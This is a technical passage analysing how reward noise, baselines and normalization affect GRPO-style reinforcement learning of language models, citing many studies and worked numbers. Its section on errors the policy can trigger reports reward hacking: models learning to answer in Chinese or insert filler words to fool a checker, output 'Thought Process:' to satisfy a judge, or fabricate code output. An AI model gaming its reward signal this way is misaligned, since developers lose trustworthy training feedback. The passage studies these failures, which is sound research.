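Using the group mean in a mirror-descent step has the same effect as raising the penalty coefficient from $\lambda$ to $\lambda G/(G-1)$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) notes that this rescaling does not change the objective. The rescaling matters only if groups differ in size. Suppose a system discards responses that run too long, which leaves one prompt with four responses and another with 16. The group mean then shrinks the expected gradient by 25 percent for the first prompt and by 6 percent for the second.

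Leave-one-out also scales up the noise. Each advantage contains the response's own noise, with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average noise of the other $G-1$ responses, with variance $\sigma^2/(G-1)$. The total variance is $\sigma^2G/(G-1)$, compared with $\sigma^2(G-1)/G$ when the baseline is the group mean.

| $G$ | Expected gradient, group mean (true gradient = 1) | Noise variance, group mean | Noise variance, leave-one-out |
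|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 $\sigma^2$ | 2.00 $\sigma^2$ |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 $\sigma^2$ | 1.33 $\sigma^2$ |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.88 $\sigma^2$ | 1.14 $\sigma^2$ |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.98 $\sigma^2$ | 1.02 $\sigma^2$ |

Both baselines have the same signal-to-noise ratio, so when group sizes are equal, choosing between them amounts to choosing a step size.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that the gradient in these methods is a *U-statistic*, which here means an average over all pairs of responses. For leave-one-out it can be written as

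$$\frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac12\,(r_i-r_j)\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_j\mid x)\big)$$

so within each pair, the update favours the response with the higher reward. Zhou and colleagues compare this with an oracle that knows $v_k$ and prove that the two become equivalent as the number of samples grows. With the oracle's baseline the noise variance would be $\sigma^2$, so estimating the baseline from a group of eight adds 14 percent, while a group of two doubles it.

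Larger groups thus give a better baseline, but for the same number of responses they leave fewer prompts per update. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) divides the variance of the gradient into a component between prompts, $c_1$, and two components within prompts, $c_2$ and $c_3$. By the standard theory of U-statistics, $B$ prompts with $G$ responses each give a total of

$$\frac{1}{B}\Big(c_1+\frac{c_2}{G}+\frac{c_3}{G(G-1)}\Big)$$

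where the last term comes from estimating the baseline. If the total number of responses $BG$ is fixed, the minimum is at $G=1+\sqrt{c_3/c_1}$. The best group size therefore doesn't depend on the budget, which Zhou and colleagues also found in their experiments.

A shared baseline makes the errors within a group depend on each other. If one response's reward is too high by chance, the baseline for the others rises and their advantages fall. For both baselines, the noise in any two advantages has a correlation of $-1/(G-1)$, which is $-1$ in a group of two and about $-0.14$ in a group of eight. Errors can still average out over successive updates, because each update draws new responses. But a group of eight contains only seven independent comparisons. The group mean cancels when two sampled responses are compared, because $(r_i-\bar r)-(r_j-\bar r)=r_i-r_j$, so its noise only shifts sampled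 responses relative to those outside the group.

Even $v_k$ is not always the best baseline. If the policy has changed since it generated the responses, the update has to reweight them by the ratio of new to old probability. Li, Lan and Qi (2026) show in *When Right Meets Wrong* that when this ratio tends to be higher for correct responses, a baseline slightly above $v_k$ gives a less noisy estimate. They report that this correction cut gradient variance by 25 to 35 percent.

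### A bias among groups with mixed rewards

In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) assume rewards of 0 or 1 and consider only groups with at least one correct and one wrong response, because the advantages in a unanimous group are all zero. They prove that the estimated advantage in these mixed groups is too low on average if the pass rate $p$ (the probability that the policy answers correctly) is below $1/2$, and too high if $p>1/2$. This result seems to contradict the calculation for the group mean.

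With $p=0.1$ and eight responses per group, about 43 percent of groups contain no correct response. In the rest, the group mean averages 0.176 instead of 0.1. A wrong response in a mixed group gets an average advantage of $-0.168$ instead of $-0.1$, and a correct one gets 0.79 instead of 0.9. If $p$ is below $1/G$, the advantages in a mixed group are always underestimated, because a single correct response already raises the group mean to $1/G$.

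The proof is sound, but it doesn't show that the update is biased. The averaging condition applies to the mean over all groups the policy could draw, including unanimous ones. For wrong responses, the value of $-0.168$ in mixed groups and the zeros in unanimous groups average to $-0.0875$, exactly $1-1/8$ times the true advantage. The 0.79 for correct responses reflects the same shrinkage, and leave-one-out removes it in both cases. Yang and colleagues also note that the error averages to zero over all groups.

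Some systems discard unanimous groups and replace them with groups for other prompts. This doesn't introduce a bias either, as Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prompts Live on an Arc*. A unanimous group contributes nothing to the update, so leaving it out only changes the overall scale. Fewer groups remain for the prompt with $p=0.1$, but they produce larger updates.

Yang and colleagues also propose a method that gives more weight to hard prompts, and report better results on five mathematics benchmarks. The improvement may be real, but the extra weight could help even if there were no bias to correct.

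### Normalization is not linear

Of the four parts of the error, only the one from normalization generally has a mean that is nonzero and differs between responses. Normalization divides the rewards by a standard deviation computed from those same noisy rewards, so the normalized advantage is not a linear function of the rewards. Averaging normalized advantages over many updates therefore gives a different result from averaging the rewards first and then normalizing.

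The extreme case is a group of two, where normalization keeps only the sign of the difference in reward, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes. Suppose a judge always gives response $a$ a score of 0.5. It gives response $b$ 0.4 three times out of four and 1.0 otherwise, so $b$ has the higher average, 0.55. In groups that contain both, the advantage of $b$ without normalization averages $+0.025$, so enough updates will favour it. With normalization, $a$ gets $+1$ in three groups out of four and $-1$ in the fourth, an average of $+0.5$. The noise in the scores was fresh in each group, but normalization turned it into a persistent error in favour of the worse response, so more updates only make the policy more certain of the wrong choice.

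This reversal cannot happen with binary verdicts. Suppose the checker accepts two responses in a group of any size with probabilities $\alpha$ and $\beta$, independently of each other and of the rest. Their normalized advantages differ only if the checker accepts exactly one of them, and the standard deviation is the same whichever one it accepts. The average difference is therefore $\alpha-\beta$ times a positive number, so normalization changes the strength of the preference but not its direction.

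Normalization can also change the policy that training converges to. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* includes an experiment that gave a 9-billion-parameter model a bonus for diverse answers. For groups of four, theory predicted that one of two answers would end up with a probability of 0.875 without normalization and 0.686 with it. The model trained with normalization reached 0.695. More training would not have removed the difference, although this setting is unusual because the reward depended on the whole group.

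### One false failure among eight

Suppose all eight responses to a prompt are correct, but the checker wrongly fails one. The true advantages are all zero, so the whole update is error. The rewards the checker assigns have a mean of 0.875 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.875\times0.125}\approx0.331$.

| Formula | Advantage, failed response | Advantage, each of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
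| Group mean | −0.875 | +0.125 |
| Leave-one-out | −1 | +0.143 |
| Normalized | −2.65 | +0.378 |

*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formulas. With $n^+$ accepted and $n^-$ rejected responses, the normalized advantage is $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$ for each accepted response and $-\sqrt{n^+/n^-}$ for each rejected one, so the failed response here gets $-\sqrt7 \approx -2.65$. It gets $-2.47$ if the standard deviation has $G-1$ in the denominator, as in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026).

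If the checker is equally likely to fail any correct response, all eight have the same expected advantage, which is zero. The effects of false failures then average out over many updates, with or without normalization, so the value of $-2.65$ adds variance but no bias. Chen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for rewards that are pure coin flips.

Normalization can increase the variance considerably. Suppose the checker fails 1 percent of correct responses. About 7.7 percent of groups then have mixed verdicts, and in those the squared normalized advantages average 1. The variance per response is about 0.077, nine times the 0.0087 that results from subtracting the group mean alone. Part of this increase is a larger overall scale, which a smaller step size would offset. Normalization also raises the average squared advantage by a factor of 4.5 for a prompt with a pass rate of 50 percent,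 so relative to such a prompt, false failures count about twice as much as they would without normalization.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) shows more generally that the lower bound on the variance of a normalized gradient is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. Prompts whose rewards hardly differ therefore tend to produce the noisiest updates.

*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) shows that when scores are on an open-ended scale, a single faulty score can also nearly erase the differences among the good ones. Suppose seven scores average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a fault gives the eighth response a score of 10. The group's standard deviation rises to about 3.1. After normalization, two sound responses with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 then differ by 0.13 instead of about 2. Without normalization, they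 differ by 0.4 with or without the faulty score.

### How noise shrinks the signal

In a large group, the standard deviation of the observed rewards is close to $\sqrt{V+\sigma^2}$. Without noise it would be $\sqrt V$. Noise therefore multiplies the expected normalized advantage by

$$\sqrt{\frac{V}{V+\sigma^2}}$$

For a prompt with true rewards of 0 and 1 and pass rate $p$, the true variance is $V=p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50 percent and 0.0475 at 95 percent, so the same noise does more damage on the easier prompt:

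| Standard deviation of the noise, $\sigma$ | Signal that remains, pass rate 50% | Signal that remains, pass rate 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 91% |
| 0.3 | 86% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 40% |

This loss is a bias, and further updates don't remove it. It is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it slows learning on that prompt without changing which responses the update prefers. Without normalization, noise that averages to zero doesn't shrink the expected advantage at all. (If the noise consists of flipped verdicts, the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers shrinks too, as El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) show in *Noise-corrected GRPO*.)

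Normalization gives every group the same total squared advantage, so noise makes up a larger share of that total when the signal is weaker. With $\sigma=0.3$, noise accounts for 26 percent of the total at a pass rate of 50 percent and 65 percent at a pass rate of 95 percent. Consistent with this analysis, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division by the standard deviation improved performance when rewards were dense and noisy but made little difference when they were sparse and noise-free.

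### The arcsine objective

Even without reward noise, normalization changes what training maximizes. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, and replace the mean and standard deviation of the group with their exact values under the policy, $p$ and $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The baseline term has mean zero, and the expected gradient is

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{r-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]=\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\big)$$

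Normalized training thus increases the sum of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over prompts instead of the sum of the pass rates $p$. Davis and Recht (2025) derived this in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, and Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) build on it in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. Raising a pass rate from 50 to 60 percent adds 0.20 to this objective, while raising it from 89 to 99 percent, or from 1 to 11 percent, adds 0.48.

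*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) agrees with the arcsine formula, although its weight of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is largest at a pass rate of 50 percent, where the arcsine formula's weight is smallest. The paper's weight applies to the gap between the average scores of correct and wrong responses, while the arcsine formula weights the gradient of the pass rate. At the start of an update, the gradient of the gap in log-probability is $\nabla p/(p(1-p))$, and multiplying it by the paper's weight gives $\nabla p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, as in the arcsine formula.

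Real groups are small, which weakens the effect. Davis and Recht also derive the exact objective for a finite group. They fix the rewards of the other $G-1$ responses, so the advantage of the remaining response takes one value if it is correct and a lower one if it is wrong. The expected gradient is then a positive multiple of $\nabla p$. For groups of eight, the multiple is 1.86 for a pass rate of 50 percent and 2.47 for 95 percent, so the easier prompt gets a third more weight. The arcsine formula would give it 2.3 times the weight of the harder prompt.

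The multiple is always positive, so each prompt taken alone has the same best policy as before. Davis and Recht therefore see no general reason to prefer either objective, but they expect the choice to affect how training proceeds when many prompts share one model.

Dividing by the standard deviation $s$ of a prompt's rewards affects error averaging in the same way as changing the penalty coefficient from $\lambda$ to $\lambda s$. If the prompt's pass rate rises from 50 to 95 percent, $s$ falls from about 0.5 to 0.22, so errors late in training count 2.3 times as much as early ones. The weighted theorem of Kitamura and colleagues allows the coefficient to change, but here $s$ is computed from the same rewards it weights, so even errors that are fresh at each update may not cancel.

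The same nonlinearity affects every other term in the reward. Yao and colleagues point out that a KL penalty subtracted from the reward before normalization changes both the mean and the standard deviation of the group, so its effect is no longer additive. They apply the penalty after computing the advantages instead.

Wang and colleagues are mainly concerned about lucky guesses. If one response out of 16 is correct, its normalized advantage is $\sqrt{15}\approx3.87$, compared with 1 for a correct response in an evenly split group, even if it only guessed the right option in a multiple-choice question. If a policy reasons its way to the answer 10 percent of the time and otherwise guesses among four options, guesses make up 69 percent of its correct responses. The large advantage again adds mostly variance. If all 16 responses are guesses, the $+3.87$ for the correct one and the $-0.26$ for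 each of the others add up to zero, so guessing itself gets no net reinforcement.

Wang and colleagues gave correct responses an advantage of fixed size instead of a normalized one, and rescaled the advantages of wrong responses to balance them. In a model with half a billion parameters, this raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 34.2 to 36.6 percent. The gain was 4.5 points on the four benchmarks with few possible answers and 0.2 points on the other four. Some of these benchmarks are small, and on one the rise from 6.0 to 10.8 percent means nine right answers out of 83 instead of five. Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division, also averaged 34.2 percent, so removing normalization alone made no difference in this experiment.

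## Which reward errors average out and which stay

Averaging removes an error only if the scorer draws it anew each time. To separate the part that goes from the part that stays, write the reward that response $y$ receives at update $k$ as

$$\tilde r_k(y)=r(y)+d(y)+\xi_k(y)$$

Here $r(y)$ is the true reward, the score that response $y$ should get by the developers' intended standard. The *persistent error* $d(y)$ is the scorer's average verdict on $y$ minus the true reward, and the *fresh error* $\xi_k(y)$ is the difference between this particular verdict and that average. A test suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it every time, so its error is entirely persistent. A judge whose verdicts vary randomly usually makes both errors.

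After $k$ mirror-descent steps, the policy is

$$\pi_k(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\exp\Big(\frac k\lambda\big(r(y)+d(y)+\bar\xi_k(y)\big)\Big)$$

The average fresh error $\bar\xi_k(y)$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt k$, but $d(y)$ keeps its full size. The policy therefore converges on the response $\hat y$ with the highest $r+d$, which may not be the best response $y^*$. Since $\hat y$ does at least as well as $y^*$ on $r+d$, the final loss is at most the difference between their persistent errors:

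$$r(y^*)-r(\hat y)\;\le\;d(\hat y)-d(y^*)$$

Suppose a judge accepts a plainly worded correct answer 80 percent of the time and a confidently worded wrong answer 85 percent of the time. If it scores both at every update, the wrong answer gains an average of 0.05 points on the correct one per update, with a standard deviation of 0.54. The probability that the correct answer has the higher total reward is about 0.18 after 100 updates and 0.002 after 1,000. Averaging reduces the fresh noise that partly hid the judge's bias, which leaves the policy more exposed to that bias.

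### Three kinds of mean error

How much harm a persistent error does depends on how it varies across the responses to a prompt. It can be split into

$$d(y)=a+c\,r(y)+h(y)$$

where $a$ is the same for every response to the prompt, $c\,r(y)$ is proportional to the true reward, and $h(y)$ depends on other features of the response, such as its length or wording. The average observed reward is then $a+(1+c)\,r(y)+h(y)$.

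The baseline removes $a$, but the factor $1+c$ still rescales the signal. For example, a cautious judge that gives 0.7 to a perfect response and 0.2 to a worthless one has $a=0.2$ and $c=-0.5$, so the policy learns from it at half speed. If $1+c$ is zero, the policy learns nothing from the prompt, and if it is negative, the policy learns the opposite of what the developers wanted.

When the rest of the signal is sound, only $h$ can change which responses the policy ends up favoring. Even $h$ does no lasting damage as long as some correct response still has the highest average score. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case with a checker that rejected every answer in English. They trained two models to add decimal numbers. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to insert repetitive English words that confused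 the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than with an accurate checker.

### Flipped verdicts

Many analyses assume that the checker makes its mistakes by coin flip. It accepts a wrong response with probability $\rho^+$, the false-positive rate, and rejects a correct one with probability $\rho^-$, the false-negative rate. For true rewards of 0 or 1, the average observed reward is

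$$\mathbb E[\tilde r\mid r]=\rho^++(1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r$$

so the mean error has a constant part and a proportional part, but $h$ is zero. With $\rho^+=0.1$ and $\rho^-=0.2$, correct responses score 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1. The gap is 0.7 instead of 1, and without normalization the expected gradient shrinks by the same factor.

The factor $J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$ is called Youden's index. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports error rates for two checkers on the MATH-500 benchmark. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so $J\approx0.90$. A language-model checker rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones, so $J\approx0.50$.

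With a reference KL penalty, shrinking the signal has the same effect as strengthening the penalty:

$$0.7\,\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=0.7\Big(\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\frac{\beta}{0.7}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

Training with these flips thus aims at the same policy as training on clean rewards with a penalty $1/0.7\approx1.43$ times as strong. A proximal penalty grows by the same factor, but 43 percent more updates make up for it. With a reference penalty, the loss is permanent, and El Mansouri and colleagues prove that GRPO then settles at a strictly lower pass rate than with clean rewards. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) find no permanent loss in their model, which has no KL penalty. Its pass rate approaches 100 percent whenever $J>0$, and the flips only slow the rise.

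The size of the permanent loss depends on $\beta$. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 10 percent of the time. The exact solution of the penalized problem multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ with clean rewards and by $e^{0.7/\beta}$ with flips. For $\beta=0.3$, the pass rate ends at 76 percent with clean rewards and 53 percent with flips. For $\beta=0.04$, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the pass rate is practically 100 percent in both cases.

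Flips also make it harder to tell responses apart, and the number of scorings needed to do so grows faster than $1/J$ as $J$ shrinks. With flip rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the average gap between a correct and a wrong response reaches three times its standard error after about five scorings of each. With rates of 0.4 and 0.5, where $J=0.1$, this takes about 440 scorings of each.

### A correction for known flip rates

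If the flip rates are known, one can transform the verdicts so that they are right on average. El Mansouri and colleagues use

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of correct ones, the corrected reward is 1.29 for an acceptance and −0.14 for a rejection. A correct response then receives an average reward of $0.8\times1.29-0.2\times0.14=1$, and a wrong one averages 0.

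GRPO's normalization cancels this correction, because shifting and rescaling all rewards in a group leaves the normalized advantages unchanged. For GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without noise. They compute it by subtracting the variance due to flips from the variance of the corrected rewards, then taking the square root. The correction formula works unchanged for Dr. GRPO, which doesn't normalize.

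The first experiments trained small models with Dr. GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and artificially flipped verdicts from an accurate checker. The runs used groups of five, ten passes over the data and $\beta=0.01$. They left out ratio clipping, which would have recovered part of the loss. With clean rewards, Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.3 percent and Llama-3.2-1B 65.7 percent.

| $\rho^+$, $\rho^-$ | $J$ | Qwen, uncorrected | Qwen, corrected | Llama, uncorrected | Llama, corrected |
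|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.2% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

Accuracy falls steadily as the flip rates rise. On MATH, a harder benchmark, the loss varied widely between models. With flip rates of 0.3 and 0.4, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 52.2 to 24.9 percent, and the correction raised it to 31.6 percent. Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2 points.

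El Mansouri and colleagues then replaced the artificial flips with real reward models. To estimate the flip rates, they set aside 20 percent of the data and altered half of the correct answers to make them wrong. AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2 percent of wrong answers and rejected 39 percent of correct ones. For a Llama-based reward model, the rates were 22 and 32 percent. With Dr. GRPO on GSM8K, the correction added 2.3 to 6.7 points. Llama-3.2-1B gained the most, rising from 52.5 to 59.2 percent with AceMath-7B-RM as the scorer. On APPS, a set of programming problems, the reward model accepted 53 percent of wrong programs, and the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

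The correction may not explain much of this. In Dr. GRPO, the baseline already removes $\rho^+$, so the correction only adds a division by $J$. The experiments used one pair of flip rates for all prompts, so with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 every advantage grew by a factor of 1.43. El Mansouri and colleagues used the Adam optimizer, which largely cancels a constant factor in the gradient. The remaining effect is mainly a weaker KL penalty relative to the reward, as if $\beta$ had been 0.007 instead of 0.01. Such a small change is unlikely to explain why Llama-3.2-1B gained 11 points and ended up 5 points above the run with clean rewards.

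The GRPO runs give an idea of how much results varied by chance. El Mansouri and colleagues tested a version with corrected rewards and ordinary normalization, which by their own argument is equivalent to uncorrected GRPO. With the Llama-based reward model, this version reached 72.8 percent, while uncorrected GRPO reached 76.5 percent. The full correction reached 79.1 percent, but its gain of 2.7 points over uncorrected GRPO is smaller than the difference between the two equivalent versions. Each setting was run with only one seed.

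*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports a similar test with flip rates of 0.1 and 0.2 and five seeds. Two corrections scored higher than uncorrected training and close to clean-reward training, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. Egashira and colleagues describe this kind of correction as effectively a change in the learning rate.

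### Training with checkers that err at random

Several other experiments support the prediction that fresh flips mostly slow learning. Rad and colleagues used various flip rates to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs. Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. But accuracy did not depend only on $J$. At $J=0.3$, Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 16.0 percent when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 percent when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 percent for clean rewards.

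Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems and drew new errors each time a problem came up. In their main experiment, an error reversed the test results of the whole group. This turns every normalized advantage $A_i$ into $-A_i$, so with error probability $q$ the average advantage is $(1-2q)A_i$. Late in training, the average share of tests passed was 0.890 without errors. It stayed within 1 point of that for error rates up to 20 percent and was 2 points lower at 30 percent. The experiment used only 90 validation problems and a few seeds, so the true losses could be larger. At a 20 percent error rate, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

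Errors in single responses' rewards lowered scores more than errors that reversed a whole group's rewards. At a 10 percent error rate, the best score was 0.864 with single-response errors, 0.891 with whole-group errors and 0.900 with clean rewards. Normalization may partly explain the difference. When all eight responses in a group are correct, reversing all their rewards leaves every advantage at zero. Flipping each reward independently at a 10 percent rate produces mixed rewards in 57 percent of such groups, and normalization turns these into full-sized updates.

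Tolerance of reward errors also depends on the model. Lv and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, reversed the rewards on 40 percent of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent without reversals. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 percent reversed, even though $J$ was still 0.4, which the theory of coin flips doesn't predict.

### Wrong answer keys

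*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) seems to contradict these results, but it tested a different kind of error, as Gupta and Joshi point out. Its wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes. A policy that repeats such a mistake earns a reward every time, so the error is persistent and favours a response the policy actually produces. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong references grew, with measurable losses at 20 to 30 percent and no safe threshold. Averaged over five benchmarks, the loss grew from 1.5 points with 10 percent wrong references to 9.8 points when all were supposed to be wrong, though about a sixth of these turned out to be correct. A correction for flip rates failed even with the true rates, as one would expect, because rescaling the reward cannot remove $h$.

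A wrong reference answer does much less harm if the policy never produces it. Every response to the prompt then scores zero, so all advantages are zero and the prompt is wasted. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls such labels inactive, and calls a label active if the policy can produce responses that match it. This may explain why *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found good results with 60 percent wrong labels. Its wrong labels were correct answers with small random changes, which a policy would rarely produce. With 90 percent wrong labels, about 120 correct ones were left, and the model did worse than one trained on a single correct example.

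### Errors the policy can trigger

The worst outcomes come from features that always earn a reward. Egashira and colleagues modified an accurate checker so that it also accepted any response containing a specific word. Training with the unmodified checker reached 85.6 percent accuracy. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6 percent when it was "python". The models trained with "Certainly" mostly kept reasoning correctly, but those trained with "python" wrote code-like text and made up its output.

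Exact mirror-descent steps would explain a plateau in accuracy but not a collapse. Accepted responses, which are either correct or contain the word, all have the same average reward, so the odds between any two of them never change. The policy ends up as the starting model restricted to accepted responses. If 20 percent of the starting model's responses are correct and another 10 percent are wrong but contain the word, the final accuracy is $0.2/0.3\approx67$ percent. Accuracy can never fall below the initial 20 percent. A fall to 0.6 percent therefore depends on something outside the exact theory, such as the small number of responses in each update or the parameters that all responses share.

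Egashira and colleagues also tried using an accurate checker at some training steps. In the idealized theory, even rare accurate checks give correct responses a lead over wrong ones that contain the word. An accurate check every tenth step was enough to overcome most of the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required one every second step. In most cases the models kept the rewarded feature and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, which earns the full reward from both checkers.

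Language-model judges have such weaknesses even when nobody adds them deliberately. Plesner and colleagues replaced their program tests with judges that predicted whether the code would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 early in training, then fell while the scores the judge gave kept rising. In another case from Gupta and Joshi, 94 percent of a policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which its judge accepted as an answer.

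### Long responses almost never recur

So far, each response has had its own error, which averages out when the scorer rates the same response many times. But a language model hardly ever repeats a response. If the typical token had a probability of 0.9, a particular 1,000-token response would have a probability of about $10^{-46}$.

What does recur is features of responses, such as a method of solution, a format or a length. Rad and colleagues accordingly group the responses to a prompt into a small number of recurring reasoning modes and treat each mode as one action. More generally, suppose the policy can only adjust the weights $\theta$ of a list of features $\phi(y)$:

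$$\pi_\theta(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(y)}$$

The gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y)$ is then $\phi(y)$ minus its average under the policy, so an error $\epsilon_i$ on response $i$ changes the weights in proportion to

$$\epsilon_i\,\big(\phi(y_i)-\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}[\phi]\big)$$

If a model has one weight for each feature in a list, reward errors on different responses with the same feature add up in the same weight. A neural network has no such list, but an update on one response also changes the probabilities of similar responses.

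This pooling can average out some persistent errors. A fixed reward model makes the same mistake whenever it scores the same text, but each text comes up only once, so if its mistakes vary unpredictably from one response to the next, they average out. The part of the error that depends on features of the responses remains.

Suppose a reward model's random mistakes have a standard deviation of 0.3, and it also gives long responses an undeserved bonus of 0.05. After 1,000 updates with eight responses each, half of them long, the difference between the average random mistakes on long and short responses has a standard deviation of about 0.007. The bonus is still 0.05, so it now accounts for most of the error in the comparison between long and short responses, even though it is much smaller than a typical mistake on a single response.

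The GSM8K results of El Mansouri and colleagues allow a rough check of whether persistent errors do more harm than random ones. Their reward models are deterministic, so they repeat the same mistake on the same text. If these mistakes affected training like random flips, a reward model should do about as well as artificial flips with the same $J$. The Llama-based reward model has $J=0.46$, but uncorrected training with it reached 72.6 percent for the Qwen policy and 64.0 percent for the Llama policy, well above the 65.9 and 53.0 percent for artificial flips at $J=0.5$. AceMath-7B-RM, with $J=0.59$, did better than the artificial flips suggest for Qwen and somewhat worse for Llama. So the mistakes of a fixed reward model were mostly no more harmful than fresh noise. This is weak evidence, because the reward models' flip rates came from artificially altered answers, which may be easier or harder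 to judge than a policy's real mistakes.

Errors tied to style also appear to persist. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained on the scores of a model that grades individual reasoning steps. Rephrasing the policy's responses removed 43 percent of its gain in reward.

Pooling has limits because two solutions to a mathematics problem can share almost no text and still end in the same wrong number, so an error in the answer key can affect both. A large network can also learn the specific reward errors on prompts it sees repeatedly. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Llama fitted corrupted labels in mathematics almost as fast as clean ones, and that its test performance suffered when half the labels were wrong. Qwen tolerated up to 70 percent wrong labels in mathematics and science, but not on graph problems.

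### Scoring a response more than once

If a sampled judge grades the same response $m$ times and the trainer uses the average, the variance of the fresh error falls from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2/m$. Without normalization or clipping, $m$ mirror-descent steps with one verdict each and a penalty $m$ times as large give the same gain.

In real training, later updates also bring new responses, which reduce sampling error as well. Whether repeated scoring is worthwhile then depends on cost. Let $V$ be the variance, across responses, of the judge's average verdict. Each response contributes a variance of $V+\sigma^2/m$. If generating a response costs $g$ and one verdict costs $v$, the variance for a given budget is smallest at

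$$m=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{V}\cdot\frac gv}$$

If a judge accepts 90 percent of good responses and 10 percent of bad ones, and good and bad responses are equally common, then $\sigma^2=0.09$ and $V=0.16$. When generating a response takes ten times as much compute as a verdict, the optimum is about 2.4 verdicts per response. When the two take the same amount, one verdict is enough.

Averaging rewards before normalizing them can give a different result from averaging afterwards, because normalized advantages are not linear in the rewards. In the earlier group of two, response $a$ always scored 0.5, while $b$ scored 0.4 three times out of four and 1.0 otherwise, and training favoured $a$ despite its lower average. If the trainer averages three verdicts per response before normalizing, $b$ scores higher 58 percent of the time, so training favours the better response. The order also matters with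 ratio clipping, because the sign of the advantage determines which clipping limit applies.

Averaging verdicts before normalizing can make matters worse when the responses in a group are equally good. In the earlier example of eight correct responses and a 1 percent rate of false failures, one verdict per response gave mixed scores in 7.7 percent of groups. With four verdicts per response, at least one of the 32 is wrong in 27.5 percent of groups, and normalization scales up even a small difference in the averages to the size of a large one. Taking the majority of three verdicts per response instead leaves only 0.24 percent of groups with mixed scores.

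None of this reduces the judge's persistent error, which is the same in every verdict. Using different judges helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the votes of nine leading models were worth about as much as two independent votes.

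## How early errors change what is sampled later

In real training, only responses sampled from the current policy get scores. If a good response gets too low a score early on, the update makes the policy less likely to produce it again, so the scores that would correct the mistake come less often.

### A correct mean and a growing variance

The earlier estimate for sampled responses, which divides each advantage by the response's probability, is an example of *importance weighting*. If the policy draws a single response $y_k$ with observed reward $\tilde r_k$, and there is no baseline, the estimate becomes

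$$\hat r_k(y)=\frac{\mathbf 1\{y_k=y\}}{\pi_k(y)}\,\tilde r_k$$

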